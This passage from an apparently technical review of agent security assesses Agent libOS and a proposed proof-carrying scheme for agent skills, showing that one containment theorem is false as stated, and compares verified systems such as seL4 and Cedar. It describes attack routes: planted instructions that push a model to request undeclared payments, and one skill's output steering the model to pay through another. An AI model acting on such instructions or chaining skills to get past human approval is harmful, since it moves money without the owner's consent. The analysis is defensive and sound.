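Nearly everything around the agent must be trusted, including the Python interpreter, the database, the host's operating system, the service providers and the person who gives approvals. Zhang describes the guarantee at dispatch as deliberately weaker than one at commit. If C revokes D's grant after the request has left for the payment service, Agent libOS cannot recall it. After a crash, it marks such a request as unknown and does not blindly resend it.

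### Agent skills: a proof that does not match its definition

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Metere proposes that each skill list its capabilities and come with evidence that a computer can check. The evidence has three parts. A static analysis examines the scripts for effects outside the list, a typed interface blocks any tool call outside the list, and a bounded search looks for changes that the audit log doesn't record.

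In Metere's example, a skill that summarises web pages declares that it fetches pages and reads files. The analysis finds that its script also writes to a cache, so the operator has to either declare the write or change the script. Catching such a discrepancy before the skill runs is useful, whatever the status of the theorems.

Metere states four theorems and sketches a proof of each by hand. The last combines the other three and states that every skill with the full evidence has capability containment. The definition of containment requires every capability in the session's record to belong to D, and explicitly includes calls that the software refused. The proof shows only that calls outside D never reach a tool. If a planted instruction makes the model request a payment that its skill has not declared, the interface refuses the request, but the request is still in the record, so the session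 violates containment. The theorem is therefore false as stated, though counting only effects that actually happen could repair it.

The software also does less than the paper's methods describe. By default, the static analysis searches scripts for text patterns. The first theorem requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but a pattern search can miss one that a script reaches under another name. The typed interface checks calls at run time, so it can block them reliably but does not provide a compile-time proof. The bounded search enumerates every sequence of calls. With three capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there would be 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of 100 calls. Metere estimates that the search is feasible for up to eight calls. The worked example uses 100 calls, but with a separate SMT solver that the default software does not include.

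The project has 53 passing unit tests and assumes that the surrounding runtime is correct. These limits matter because, at the highest level of verification, the runtime stops asking a person to approve irreversible actions that the skill has declared. A refund skill that declared payments could then pay anyone without approval and still satisfy containment. Metere also claims that the method prevents two skills from combining their powers, but one skill could produce text that leads the model to make a payment through the other, while each stays within its own list.

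### Effort, guarantees and trusted components

The table compares the systems by the work behind them, the strongest claim that the evidence supports and what a user must still trust.

| System | Work behind the claim | Guarantee | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EROS | Proof about a model | Confinement, if the initial checks pass | The kernel's code and the hardware |
| seL4 | 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C | The code follows its specification; fixed subjects stay within a policy | The hardware, assembly and start-up code, and any process that changes the policy |
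| Forwarder in OCPL | A reusable logic and short proofs, checked in Coq | Unknown code cannot break the pattern's invariants | The language's compiler and runtime |
| Capstone | Refinement proof, emulator and performance model | Exclusive access and immediate revocation, in the design | A future chip's fidelity to the design |
| Cedar | Lean proofs and continuous random testing | Correct decisions in the model; no known disagreement with the code | The Rust code, the policies and the data supplied |
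| TACIT | Proofs for the core types; about 1,000 lines of reusable library | Secrets stayed contained in 131 trials per model | The compiler, safe mode, the library and outside commands |
| Agent libOS | Thousands of tests | No unauthorised effect in 33 scripted tasks | The runtime, Python, the database, the host and its operators |
| Metere's skills | Four proof sketches and 53 unit tests | The interface blocks undeclared tool calls, as tested | The script analysis and the runtime |

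seL4's figures give the shop a rough idea of what a full proof of its gateway might cost. At 8,700 lines in 11 person-years, 1,000 lines would take about 15 months of one specialist's time. The true figure could be well above or below that. A gateway has no interrupts or page tables to manage, but it does depend on a database and a network, which the seL4 team did not have to model. Cedar's combination of a proved model and randomised comparison is the more realistic choice for most shops, with a full proof reserved for the few hundred lines that record revocations and compare a request with them.
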